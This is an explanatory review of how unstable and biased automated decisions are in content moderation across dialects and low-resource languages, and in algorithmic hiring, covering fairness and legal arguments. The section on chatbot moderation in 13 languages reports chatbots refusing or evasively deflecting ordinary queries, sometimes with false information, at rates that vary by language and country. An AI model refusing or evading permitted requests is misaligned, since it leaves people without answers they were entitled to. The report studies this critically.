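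Small models can fail even the first test. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) gave consistent answers to repeated multiple-choice questions only about 50% to 80% of the time. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were much more consistent. The questions covered medicine and general knowledge, so the rates for moderation could differ.

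Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran moderation requests three times on five models and compared the explanations the models gave for their decisions. Three models gave essentially the same explanation every time, and the other two varied only slightly. This shows that one trained model gives consistent explanations across runs, but a version trained with another seed might reach the opposite decision just as consistently.

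Rewording the request can have a much larger effect. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models with a paraphrased policy and, separately, with the original policy but the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. The table shows some of the results, giving first the share of harmless texts flagged and then the share of harmful texts missed.

| Model and benchmark | Original request | Policy reworded | Letters exchanged |
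|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest | 34% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |

For Llama, rewording the policy changed the decision on at least 48% of the harmless texts. Gemma flagged too much on the Ethics benchmark, but swapping which letter meant "flag" made it miss nearly half of the harmful texts. The choice of letter is as arbitrary as a random seed. But these versions are not equally accurate, so a developer who tested them would have good reason to prefer some of them.

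Gemma flagged 34% of harmless XSTest texts with the original policy and 35% with the reworded one, but it may not have flagged the same texts both times. These rates also cover whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether rewording the policy affects decisions about text on minorities more than decisions about other text.

*Case as Judge* (2026) likewise warns that small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on unchanged content. It proposes comparing each post with similar past cases and deciding the outcome by a vote among them, so that no language model has to interpret the policy each time. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that written instructions alone are too unstable to guarantee that a model follows a community's rules, partly because the model's developer can give it instructions that override the community's.

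### African American English and reclaimed slurs

Research on dialect has mostly found consistent bias. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found in 2019 that classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets all flagged African American English more often than Standard American English. Chance in how the tweets were sampled is unlikely to explain the same error across all five datasets.

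The labels are a more likely cause. The review cites evidence that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Toxic-bert, one of the eight filters that Gomez and colleagues compared, also has this problem, and developers can still download it. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that on average it gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as text in Standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. These averages come from one trained model, so they measure its bias, not how often retraining would change a decision.

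Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as signs of pride or friendship, are harder still, because the same word can have opposite meanings. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation models and Perspective API on 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or a misogynist one. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The annotators were told to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, something the text alone often doesn't show.

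Chance and Chang measured the systems' agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the values ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, every value was negative except one, which was 0.04. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a model that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the systems. WildGuard, a model designed to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

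The models gave nearly the same explanations in all three runs, so retrying a request would rarely help someone whose post a model had misread. Such consistency is expected when a model lacks cultural knowledge and treats a familiar word as a reliable clue. Random seeds may matter more for posts with conflicting clues, such as a slur surrounded by affectionate language, but Chance and Chang did not retrain any models to test this.

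Chance and Chang also tried explaining reclaimed use in the prompt. This improved the results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation models, but made them worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. The added definitions changed the most labels for the n-word, which was also the slur the models were worst at judging. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma became less likely to flag reclaimed uses after they added a sentence permitting them. It also became less likely to flag derogatory uses, so more real abuse could get through.

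Asking a model to adopt a particular group's viewpoint can also backfire. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared the judgments of 23 language models with those of different groups of annotators. Without demographic information, the models' judgments were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. Asking the models to judge as a member of a minority group moved their answers further from that group's actual judgments, especially about offensiveness.

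Most of the systems Chance and Chang tested were built on models from 2024, and newer ones may understand reclaimed language better. But better average performance wouldn't necessarily make individual decisions more stable, and a study outside moderation shows why researchers should measure the two separately. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite financial complaints in styles associated with different ages, regions, education levels and social classes, while keeping the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what each customer should receive.

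Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or richer people consistently did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a relevant fact, but the instability remained among those that passed a separate check.

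Priest then rewrote every complaint in one plain, polite style before GPT-4o-mini made its decision. The gap by education shrank by 94% and the gap by social class by 87%, but individual decisions were no more stable than before.

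## Moderation in languages and cultures with little training data

The filters that misread reclaimed slurs were at least trained on plenty of English. A moderation system may have too little training data in Tamil or Quechua to interpret the words in a post, or even to identify the language.

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data to train on, however many people speak it. Swahili has about 100 million speakers, Maghrebi Arabic 88 million, Tamil 80 million, and Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, 8 million. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners who work on these languages, including people with experience at Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the four languages, and only three specialised in Quechua. Researchers can use interviews like these to find out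 where systems go wrong, but not to measure how often.

### From a post to a decision

A moderation system first has to detect the language. Many Tamil speakers write online in "Tanglish", a mixture of Tamil and English. The interviewees said that tools often mistake mixed text in Latin letters for English, or confuse Tanglish with mixtures of English and Kannada or Telugu, which share many word roots with Tamil. Other tools fail to tell Arabic from Farsi and Urdu because the scripts overlap. Misidentifying the language can send a post to the wrong filter or moderator. One company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects that they didn't understand.

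The system may then translate the post into English, which works only if the translation software can handle the language as people write it now. Kenyan researchers said Google Translate handled an outdated form of Sheng, a blend of Swahili and English, better than newer varieties. Quechua researchers complained that companies relied on Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are unlikely to contain today's insults.

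The alternative is a multilingual model that reads the original text. Its tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words chosen mainly by how often they occur in the training text. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", has three meaningful parts: *rima-* (speak), *-nqaku* (they will) and *-ma* (emphasis). A tokenizer trained on little Quechua may split the word elsewhere, leaving the model with meaningless fragments.

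Some systems also simplify words before the model processes them. In one case, this reduced a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to the word for "sprout", and the filter missed the abuse. Informal spelling can also make different words look the same. In Tamil, *ama* means "yes" and *amma* means "mother", but people stretch both to *aammaa*, either to say "yes" enthusiastically or to insult women.

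In the next step, toxicity scoring, Google's Perspective API applied the American meanings of "dawg" and "fat". In the United States, "dawg" is a friendly word and "fat" is usually an insult. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that in Kenya, calling someone "dawg" is disrespectful, while fatness can suggest beauty and wealth.

Finally, the system compares the score with a cut-off. Earlier research cited in the interview study found that Perspective API underestimated toxicity in Swahili and Hindi but scored similar content in English and German more accurately. Suppose an insult scores 0.8 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, and the cut-off is 0.7 for both. The filter will consistently miss the Swahili insult, however often the developer retrains it. Lowering the Swahili cut-off to 0.5 to correct this bias would catch more abuse, but it could also make decisions less stable, because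 the insult's score would then be right at the cut-off and the random seed could determine whether it stays up.

### How missing context makes decisions unstable

During the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people used the Swahili word *madoadoa*, "spots", to spread hatred. The word can also describe a stained shirt. If a short post contains little else, even a fluent speaker can't tell which meaning is intended without knowing when and why someone wrote it. If half of such posts are incitement and half are harmless, the most accurate probability a model can assign is 0.5, and retraining could flip the decision even with a million labelled examples. As with a thin credit file, the uncertainty is aleatoric until the system records another fact, such as the date or the rest of the conversation.

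If only one in ten of these posts were incitement, every version of the filter would leave them all up and miss the same incitement.

There are many other words and phrases whose meaning depends on the situation:

- A message such as "you are my sweetheart" can be affectionate from a partner and part of a campaign of harassment from a stranger.
- "Shuttlecock" is an insult in India for Muslim women who wear a burka.
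- In Southeast Asia, "banana" disparages people of Asian descent who have adopted Western values, according to Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They also mention a Chinese swear word that can praise someone's talent.
- Thai protesters criticised the monarchy through food metaphors and fictional characters. Fulcrum's *When AI Becomes Less Intelligent Beyond the English-speaking World* describes how moderation systems missed these posts or flagged unrelated ones.

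Instability can also come from the labels. One interviewee gave the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in some regions and "to neglect someone" in others, so annotators from different regions label the same text differently. Most training methods then reduce those labels to a single label for each text.

Suppose 60% of annotators come from a region where a word is harmless and 40% from a region where it is an insult. If three random annotators judge each post by majority vote, about 35% of posts that use the word will be labeled "abusive", even if the posts are otherwise identical. Suppose also that a filter learns whichever label is more common among the posts in its training data that use the word. With 11 such posts, it will learn "abusive" about 15% of the time, and two filters trained on separate sets of 11 will disagree about the word 26% of the time.

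With 101 posts, "abusive" will be the more common label only about one time in a thousand. Nearly all filters will then classify the word as harmless, which is wrong for everyone in the second region. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people has replaced an arbitrary decision with a consistent error. To classify the word correctly in both regions, the developer would need to know where each annotator came from, and the filter would need some indication of where the post's author lives.

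Annotators from outside a culture can cause either problem, depending on whether they guess or share the same misunderstanding. One Tamil researcher said that companies' annotators, who are usually men, would rate the "sweetheart" message as harmless, while women who had received such messages recognised them as part of a pattern of harassment.

Researchers with small budgets often use a toxicity tool to select posts for people to label. If the tool scores coded abuse as harmless, nobody labels it, and the next filter is trained without it. Lenders face the same problem because they don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

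### Whether more data would be enough

Shahid and colleagues conclude that more data alone would not fix moderation in these languages. Their interviewees pointed to technical problems: tools designed for English split long words badly, and training methods discard the differences between annotators. The obstacles are also commercial, because companies that hold huge numbers of posts in these languages restrict access to them and spend little on labelling. In 2018–19, for example, Twitter's free service gave researchers only the previous two weeks of posts, so they couldn't trace how coded speech changed between elections. By 2022, Kenyans spreading hatred had replaced *madoadoa* with a line from a popular song.

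The commercial reason explains why researchers can't get more data, but it doesn't show that more data wouldn't help. The argument about annotators is stronger, because extra labels from the same people wouldn't resolve a regional difference in meaning.

The argument about word structure is plausible but harder to judge. A Quechua linguist reported much better results from a tokenizer based on the language's grammar. But Turkish also builds long words from many parts and usually puts the verb last, and models perform well in it. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models choose the better of two answers in 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo was right 82.9% of the time in Turkish and 85.2% in French. Turkish has far more digital text than Quechua, so plentiful data may overcome most of the difficulty. However, choosing between two machine-translated answers is easier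 than understanding slang.

More examples can even make a filter worse. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) trained filters on up to 2,000 examples in each target language and tested them on sentences designed to probe specific types of hate speech. No filter improved with more than about 500 examples, and with larger numbers the filters moved towards labelling everything harmless, which would make their decisions perfectly stable but useless. One Arabic filter trained on 2,000 examples had an F1 score (which balances missed abuse against false alarms) of 0.26, barely above the 0.23 for a filter that never flags anything.

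### Refusals and evasions in 13 languages

Chatbots also moderate their own replies. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues studied this in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the computer-security symposium NDSS 2026. They collected 1,118 statements and questions likely to trigger moderation, on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and unsafe subjects such as bomb-making. They produced versions in 13 languages using machine translation, which native speakers checked. They then sent a selection to 15 models, reaching the online ones through connections in 12 countries, and received more than 700,000 replies.

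They distinguished hard moderation, which is an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, long disclaimers, changes of subject and false information. The table shows their published rates, along with rates calculated by subtraction where they give only a total or a difference.

| Language of the query | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
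| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

Zulu speakers got the fewest straightforward answers. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in languages they have seen little of, or that tokenizers split harmless Zulu words into pieces resembling forbidden ones, but they tested neither explanation. Scarce data can't fully explain the differences between languages, since models refused most often in German, which has plenty of training text.

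The Zulu result may have a simpler explanation. Soft moderation includes irrelevant replies and requests for clarification, so the 24.9% may partly reflect poor comprehension of the questions rather than caution.

The rates also depend heavily on which model judges whether a reply is evasive. Three models judged each reply, and the majority decided. One of them, which the researchers had trained for the purpose, found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while the other two found it in 16% and 17%. In one disputed case, a chatbot had strongly disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and explained why. The custom judge classified this reply as moderation, though many people would consider it an answer. Human annotators who checked over 12,000 classifications found that the custom judge detected soft moderation correctly in 91% of cases.

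Queries sent from Russia had the highest moderation rate (33.0%, against an average of 29.8%), but which models were available there could explain much of the gap. Only three of the eight online models were available in Russia. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most of all the models tested (38.4%), but not GPT-4.1, which moderated the least (20.6%).

That explanation doesn't work for differences within a single model. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of replies to statements about German politics when the queries came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and 29% when they came from Brazil. These differences are hard to justify. Switching models could matter even more. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of replies to statements about sexuality in the German collection, and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%.

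These figures don't measure how often one model would change its reply to the same person. Lipphardt and colleagues used the models' default settings and ran each query once, although they say five runs would have been better. They had already spent €5,104 without repeats. Averages over many replies are good evidence of a steady difference between Zulu and Portuguese. But the published rate would be the same whether a quarter of Zulu queries always got an evasive reply or every Zulu query got one a quarter of the time.

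### A reward model that did no better than guessing

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. Researchers test the reward model on pairs of answers where people preferred one, and count how often it scores that answer higher. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, report that reward models are right only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages. They argue that safety training added after a model's initial training can't work well in these languages because the reward model provides no useful preference signal. They cite two studies for the figure, but it appears in only one.

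In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated English examples of preferred and rejected answers into other languages, then used the translations to train a multilingual reward model based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained a second version with an extra technique meant to strengthen it. M-RewardBench instead tested about two dozen existing models.

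| Study | Languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | 63.3% and 65.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian, Urdu | 49.4% and 49.9% |
| Gureja and colleagues, lowest language average | Arabic | 62.8% |
| Gureja and colleagues, highest language average | Portuguese | 68.7% |

Gureja and colleagues found that models did better in languages with more data, but no language average was close to 50%. The best model they tested, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% and scored at least 81.9% in every language. M-RewardBench included none of Shen and colleagues' five low-resource languages, so these results don't refute theirs. It also didn't include Tamil, Swahili or Quechua.

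The 49–50% figure comes from two versions of one fairly small reward model. Translation may have lowered it, since no model can rank answers garbled in translation. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from one study and that others should replicate it. But they also say that accuracy is at chance regardless of model size, which an experiment with a single size can't establish.

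Even if the figure holds up, it measures accuracy, not stability. An accuracy of 50% is compatible with any self-consistency from 0.5 to 1. If length is unrelated to quality, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer will be right half the time and make the same choices after every retraining. A model that in effect chooses at random will be just as accurate, but retraining will change half its choices.

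M-RewardBench shows that a more accurate model can be less consistent across languages. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate across languages than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama more often made the same choice in another language as in English.

The reward-model result is also of little help in predicting what happens to a Tamil post on a social network. Lucas and colleagues point out that reward models matter for training chatbots, whereas platforms' filters fail because what they learned in one language doesn't carry over to another.

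Their own experiment, which is closer to platform moderation, tested 20 safety classifiers on harmful content in 50 dialects of English. Accuracy was 82.8% for Standard American English and 67.1% on average for the dialects. Showing the classifiers eight examples reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy on Standard American English fell to 67.7%. Training them on dialect data nearly closed the gap and raised accuracy to 97.4%, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. The researchers take this remaining difference as evidence that later training can't fully make up for what a model didn't learn at the start. The improvement from later training is at least as striking, but it may be smaller for a language like Quechua, which has far less in common with a model's original training data than a dialect of English does.

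### What researchers have measured across runs

Researchers could test whether speakers of low-resource languages get more arbitrary decisions by retraining a filter with different random seeds and counting the posts on which the versions disagree, as Gomez and colleagues did in English. Very little evidence of this kind exists for other languages. Most studies that use several seeds report only how much the filter's overall score varies.

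The difference in accuracy between two versions of a filter is the minimum share of posts they can disagree on. If one version is 80% accurate and the other is 76%, they must disagree on at least 4% of posts, but they could disagree on as many as 44% if they make their mistakes on different posts.

*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which covers hate-speech detection in 14 languages, reports this kind of variation. So does *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, which used ten seeds for each amount of training data. Scores varied much more between seeds on specially designed test sentences than on ordinary held-out data, so a developer who tests a filter only on data like its training data may overestimate its stability.

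The clearest sign that scarce data makes training less predictable comes from speech translation, not moderation. *MGhana-ST* (2026) trained speech-translation models for Ghanaian languages and measured quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with a human translation. For Twi, the score's standard deviation across seeds was 2.20 points when the model was trained on Twi alone and 0.07 when it was trained on several languages together. For Ga, the figures were 1.63 and 0.35. The multilingual model was trained on two to eight times as much audio as any single-language model, which probably made its scores more stable. But shared training made translation worse for two other language varieties, and the multilingual model's scores also varied most between seeds for those two.

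Repeating a request takes less computation than retraining a model, but we have learned little from it about differences between languages. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran its hate-speech classifications three times and found high consistency, but it did not compare languages.

*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) had five language models label about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, both in Urdu and in English translation. The most advanced models changed their label between languages for 15.9% to 18.0% of posts, compared with 27.3% for Llama 3.1 and 31.6% for Qwen 2.5. For the typical model, abuse missed in Urdu made up only 4.3% of all posts, so most of the changes must have been of other kinds, such as from "hateful" to "offensive".

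Translation could account for much of this disagreement. When two systems translated the posts into English, the resulting labels agreed only 76.8% to 86.4% of the time. Two English versions of a post got different labels about as often as the Urdu and English versions did with the best models. If a platform translates posts before moderating them, its choice of translation system can affect the labels about as much as the decision to translate at all.

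Agreement between languages can be far lower in other tasks. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had language models judge answers in several languages and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with their judgments in English. Kappa was between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German in a reading-comprehension task, but only 0.002 for Telugu in a mathematics task with Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of language. Kappa can also be close to 0 when most judgments match. For example, if a judge approves 95% of answers in each language and the approvals are unrelated, about 90% of the judgments will match, but kappa will be 0.

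These comparisons show that a model's decision can depend on the language of the text. They don't show that the random seed affects results more for Tamil or Urdu speakers than for English speakers. A model that always flagged the Urdu version of a post and never the English version would be consistently biased.

Models have improved, though unevenly. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate-speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog. Further training on hate speech from social media reduced false alarms in every model but lowered overall performance in Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

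## Whether unequal arbitrariness is unfair, with hiring as the test

A model's predictions can be more arbitrary for one group than for another, but this alone doesn't settle whether the model treats anyone unfairly. Real data rarely isolate the question, because groups whose predictions differ in stability usually also differ in selection rates or error rates. A hypothetical employer makes the question easier to see.

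An employer uses a model to choose people to interview. Two groups of 1,000 apply, and each includes 200 qualified people. Every retrained version of the model selects 200 people from each group, 160 of them qualified and 40 not. Selection rates and error rates are equal for the two groups, but the versions don't always select the same people.

| How the versions treat applicants | Group A | Qualified people in group A | Group B | Qualified people in group B |
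|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every version selects them | 190 | 155 | 140 | 130 |
| Half of the versions select them | 20 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| Every version rejects them | 790 | 35 | 740 | 10 |

The random seed determines the result for 2% of group A and 12% of group B. Whichever version of the model the employer uses, 60 people in group B and 10 in group A miss an interview they might have been offered with another seed. It isn't obvious that the employer has wronged any of them.

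### Whether employers owe applicants a reason

The simplest complaint is that an employer owes every applicant a decision made for a reason, and a random seed is not a reason. If that is right, the employer wrongs everyone whose result depends on the seed, most of whom are in group B.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that private employers and lenders have any such general duty. They ask whose interests the reason for a decision would have to serve. If it must serve society or the applicant, an employer who ignores it has failed in a duty to them, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing. If it only has to serve the employer, the applicant is complaining that the employer pursues its own interests badly, and Creel and Hellman don't see why an employer should owe applicants efficiency.

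They give a similar answer to the complaint that like cases should be treated alike. People are alike only relative to some purpose, such as making widgets. A tool that accepts one good widget maker and rejects an equally good one is less accurate than it could be, which again is mainly the employer's problem.

Creel and Hellman mostly call a method "arbitrary" when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, which is a different problem from predictions changing with retraining. In one of their examples, the training data include only a few Williams College graduates, all of whom happen to have been terrible employees. A model might learn to reject every Williams graduate, and could do so with any seed, although a different sample of past employees would probably remove the pattern. By contrast, the invented employer's versions are equally good, so using any one of them is rational, but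 the seed still matters to the applicants.

An employer does have a duty to use the criteria it has promised to use, and it wrongs people if it rejects them because of their race, whether or not this serves its interests. Creel and Hellman also make an exception for criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate. A defendant whose risk prediction depends on the random seed therefore has a stronger complaint than a job applicant in the same position.

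This is a good argument against a general right to non-arbitrary hiring, but it doesn't settle whether an employer may expose one group to more chance than another.

### Planning for a model that changes

Ganesh and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that arbitrary predictions make it harder to plan. Applicants need some idea of how employers will decide in order to choose where to apply and how to improve their chances. But a rejected applicant might spend a year gaining the experience that one version of a model selected for, then find that the next version selects for another degree. If this happens more often to members of one group, they carry an extra burden even when the group is selected at the same rate as others.

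Creel and Hellman accept that people have an interest in planning, but doubt that this interest usually gives people a right to predictable decisions. They are not sure that an employer wrongs applicants by changing its mind, even after it has advertised its criteria.

Someone who applies once sees one rejection and can't tell whether another seed would have changed it, so the burden of unpredictability falls mainly on people who apply again or act on advice about an earlier rejection. The 35 qualified people in group A whom every version rejects have predictable results, but they can benefit from that only if they learn why they were rejected and can act on the reason. To show that a group bears this burden, researchers could check how often advice based on one version still works with the next.

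### Whether unequal exposure is discrimination

Another argument concerns how the employer decides about each group, whatever the results. If everyone is entitled to the same kind of procedure, an employer shouldn't leave six times as many decisions to chance in group B. Gomez and colleagues take this position about content moderation, and consider unequal arbitrariness discriminatory even when the difference has a clear explanation.

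Unequal arbitrariness does not seem unfair in every case. In the older census data, men received more arbitrary income predictions than women, partly because the models could easily classify most women as low earners. It would be strange to conclude from this that the models discriminated against men.

Whether the difference is unfair should depend partly on its cause. If predictions for group B are unstable because the employer has few records of its members, and the employer could get more at a reasonable cost, it is imposing an avoidable risk on them. The claim of unfairness is weaker if more of group B are close to the cut-off and no available information would separate them.

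### When many employers use one system

Creel and Hellman think systematic exclusion is the more serious wrong. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does limited harm, because the other candidates can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use the same system, anyone it misjudges may have nowhere else to apply. Creel and Hellman report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 used one company, HireVue, to screen candidates.

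Excluding someone from most jobs in a field does serious harm, so it needs a justification. A system that is bad at finding good workers doesn't provide one. Even a system that is good at this may not justify exclusion on that scale, because the harm to the people it excludes could outweigh the benefit to employers. For Creel and Hellman, arbitrariness matters only indirectly, because it removes a possible justification.

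Returning to the two groups, imagine that ten employers want the same kind of worker and that everyone applies to all ten.

| Qualified people whom all ten employers reject | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All employers use the same version | 40 | 40 |
| Each employer uses a version with its own seed | 35 | about 10 |

If each employer uses a separate version of the model, an applicant whom half of the versions select has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all ten employers. Group B, which had the more arbitrary predictions, now has far fewer qualified people who get no interviews than the other group does. Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in both groups, but in group B the mistakes fall on different people from one employer to the next.

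So reducing unequal arbitrariness can make exclusion worse. If the employers made group B's predictions as stable as group A's without making them more accurate, about 25 more qualified people in group B would be rejected by every employer. Stability is worth having if it comes from better information, but not necessarily otherwise.

Separate seeds do little for the 35 people in group A, because all the versions make the same mistake about them. Having more vendors would not always help either. Creel and Hellman point out that companies often train their models on the same few datasets, so the models learn the same accidental patterns. For example, image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on backgrounds and textures, and have labeled a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. In hiring, legal limits on what data companies may use could make their models even more alike.

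Ganesh and colleagues add that employers may adapt a shared model to their own needs. If they do, a test at one employer can't show whether the model discriminates at another, or whether both reject the same people.

### Open and hidden lotteries

Creel and Hellman propose keeping several good models and choosing one at random for each decision. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model misses only Alice and another misses only Juan. If every employer uses the same model, either Alice or Juan never gets an interview. Choosing between the models at random gives both a chance, with little or no loss to employers.

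There is a good case for a lottery when the available facts can't separate the candidates. In group B, 60 of the 120 people whose results depend on the seed are qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from the other 60. Any rule that selects half of the 120 will leave out some people for no good reason, but a lottery at least gives everyone an equal chance.

Applicants have grounds to complain about a decision that depends on a random seed, even if the seed is a kind of lottery. They don't know they are in it and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, couldn't find out by examining the deployed model alone. The draw happens only once, so an applicant who loses will lose again with the same record until the model changes. A developer could also train several versions and keep the one that favours the people it prefers.

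Gomez and colleagues call the lottery unfair because some groups are more likely to face it. In the invented case, everyone in the draw has a 50% chance, but people in group B are six times as likely to be in it. An open draw for each decision would remove the secrecy and give losers another chance, but it would not change how many people in each group depend on luck. The employer would still have to explain that difference.

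Many people dislike lotteries of this kind. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 358 American adults about what to do when two equally good models disagree. Each participant considered one of eight situations and repeatedly chose between two solutions. Participants chose a human expert in 80% of the comparisons that offered one, but a random decision in only 28% of those that offered it. They usually preferred keeping the original model to randomising, though they disliked both.

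Learning about competing models did not lower participants' overall ratings of a system's fairness. None of the situations was about hiring; the closest was a decision to put employees on probation. The survey also did not establish why people disliked randomness. The survey suggests that employers would have trouble winning support for a lottery, but it does not show that a lottery is unfair.

### The case under Canadian law

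Ganesh and colleagues argue that unequal arbitrariness can be illegal discrimination in Canada. Courts there use a test from the 2012 Supreme Court case *Moore v. British Columbia*. Claimants must show that they have a characteristic protected by human-rights law, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact.

Ganesh and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical Ontario employer with two models that perform equally well and treat groups equally on average. The models recommend the same candidates from the majority but different candidates from an ethnic minority. The employer knows this and picks one of the models anyway, and a rejected minority candidate sues.

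Ontario law protects people from discrimination based on race, so the dispute would be about the other two requirements, adverse impact and whether race was a factor. For adverse impact, Ganesh and colleagues rely on a 1989 Supreme Court decision that defines discrimination to include placing burdens on one group that others don't bear. They argue that less predictable decisions are such a burden, because they make it harder for minority candidates to decide where to apply and how to improve. They cite differences in arbitrariness between groups as evidence that race was a factor. If a court agreed, the employer could still try to justify the difference.

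The argument about adverse impact is the most uncertain part. The minority gets its usual share of interviews whichever model the employer picks, so a court would have to accept unpredictability itself as the harm. Evidence that this unpredictability had made real applicants waste time or money would strengthen the claim.

The evidence on race is also incomplete. Ganesh and colleagues' hiring experiment used 2,779 records of applications to Canadian companies. It compared people by perceived gender and found more arbitrary predictions for women. Their evidence of a racial difference comes from the experiment with photographs of faces. A real claimant would need evidence about the employer's own models, and would first have to learn that the employer had more than one, which the candidate in the hypothetical already knows.

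Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real cases to analyse and only one hiring dataset, and that their legal analysis covers only hiring in Canada. They also say that researchers have not yet agreed on how to turn differences in arbitrariness into a measure of fairness, and that training enough models to check can be too expensive.

Anti-discrimination law would not help someone whom every employer rejects for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that competition law might help by preventing one hiring model from dominating a sector. One proposal they discuss would stop developers from being the sole owners of their training data. But if several companies then trained models on the same data, those models might still reject the same people.

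### Human rights and the coin-flipping judge

Gomez and colleagues base their argument about moderation on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. Article 19 allows restrictions on speech only if they are set out in law and necessary for a purpose such as protecting other people's rights. Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing before an impartial court, and Articles 2 and 26 prohibit discrimination.

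Gomez and colleagues compare a toxicity filter to a judge who secretly flips a coin to decide whether a post can stay online. The judge isn't following a rule, and nobody can challenge a coin flip they don't know about. If the judge flips the coin more often in cases about some groups, the procedure also discriminates. They argue that the procedure violates people's rights even when the coin happens to produce the correct decision.

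The comparison to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases exaggerates the role of chance in the experiment. The 34% is the arbitrariness rate, which counts even texts on which only one filter gave a different result from the rest.

The treaty also binds states, not companies, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. It affects companies indirectly, through national laws and international principles for business. Applying Article 14 to a platform is even harder to justify, because the article is about courts. A judge clearly owes people a decision based on law, but Creel and Hellman deny that private employers have a comparable duty to applicants.

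Little of the argument about speech carries over to hiring. Article 26 is more relevant, because it requires states to have laws that protect people from discrimination. But it doesn't specify whether unequal arbitrariness counts as discrimination, so a job applicant would still have to rely on national employment law.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* is about

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in the United States in February 2023. Workday's software screens job applicants for many employers. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities,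 and that training them on employers' existing workforces may reproduce past bias. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

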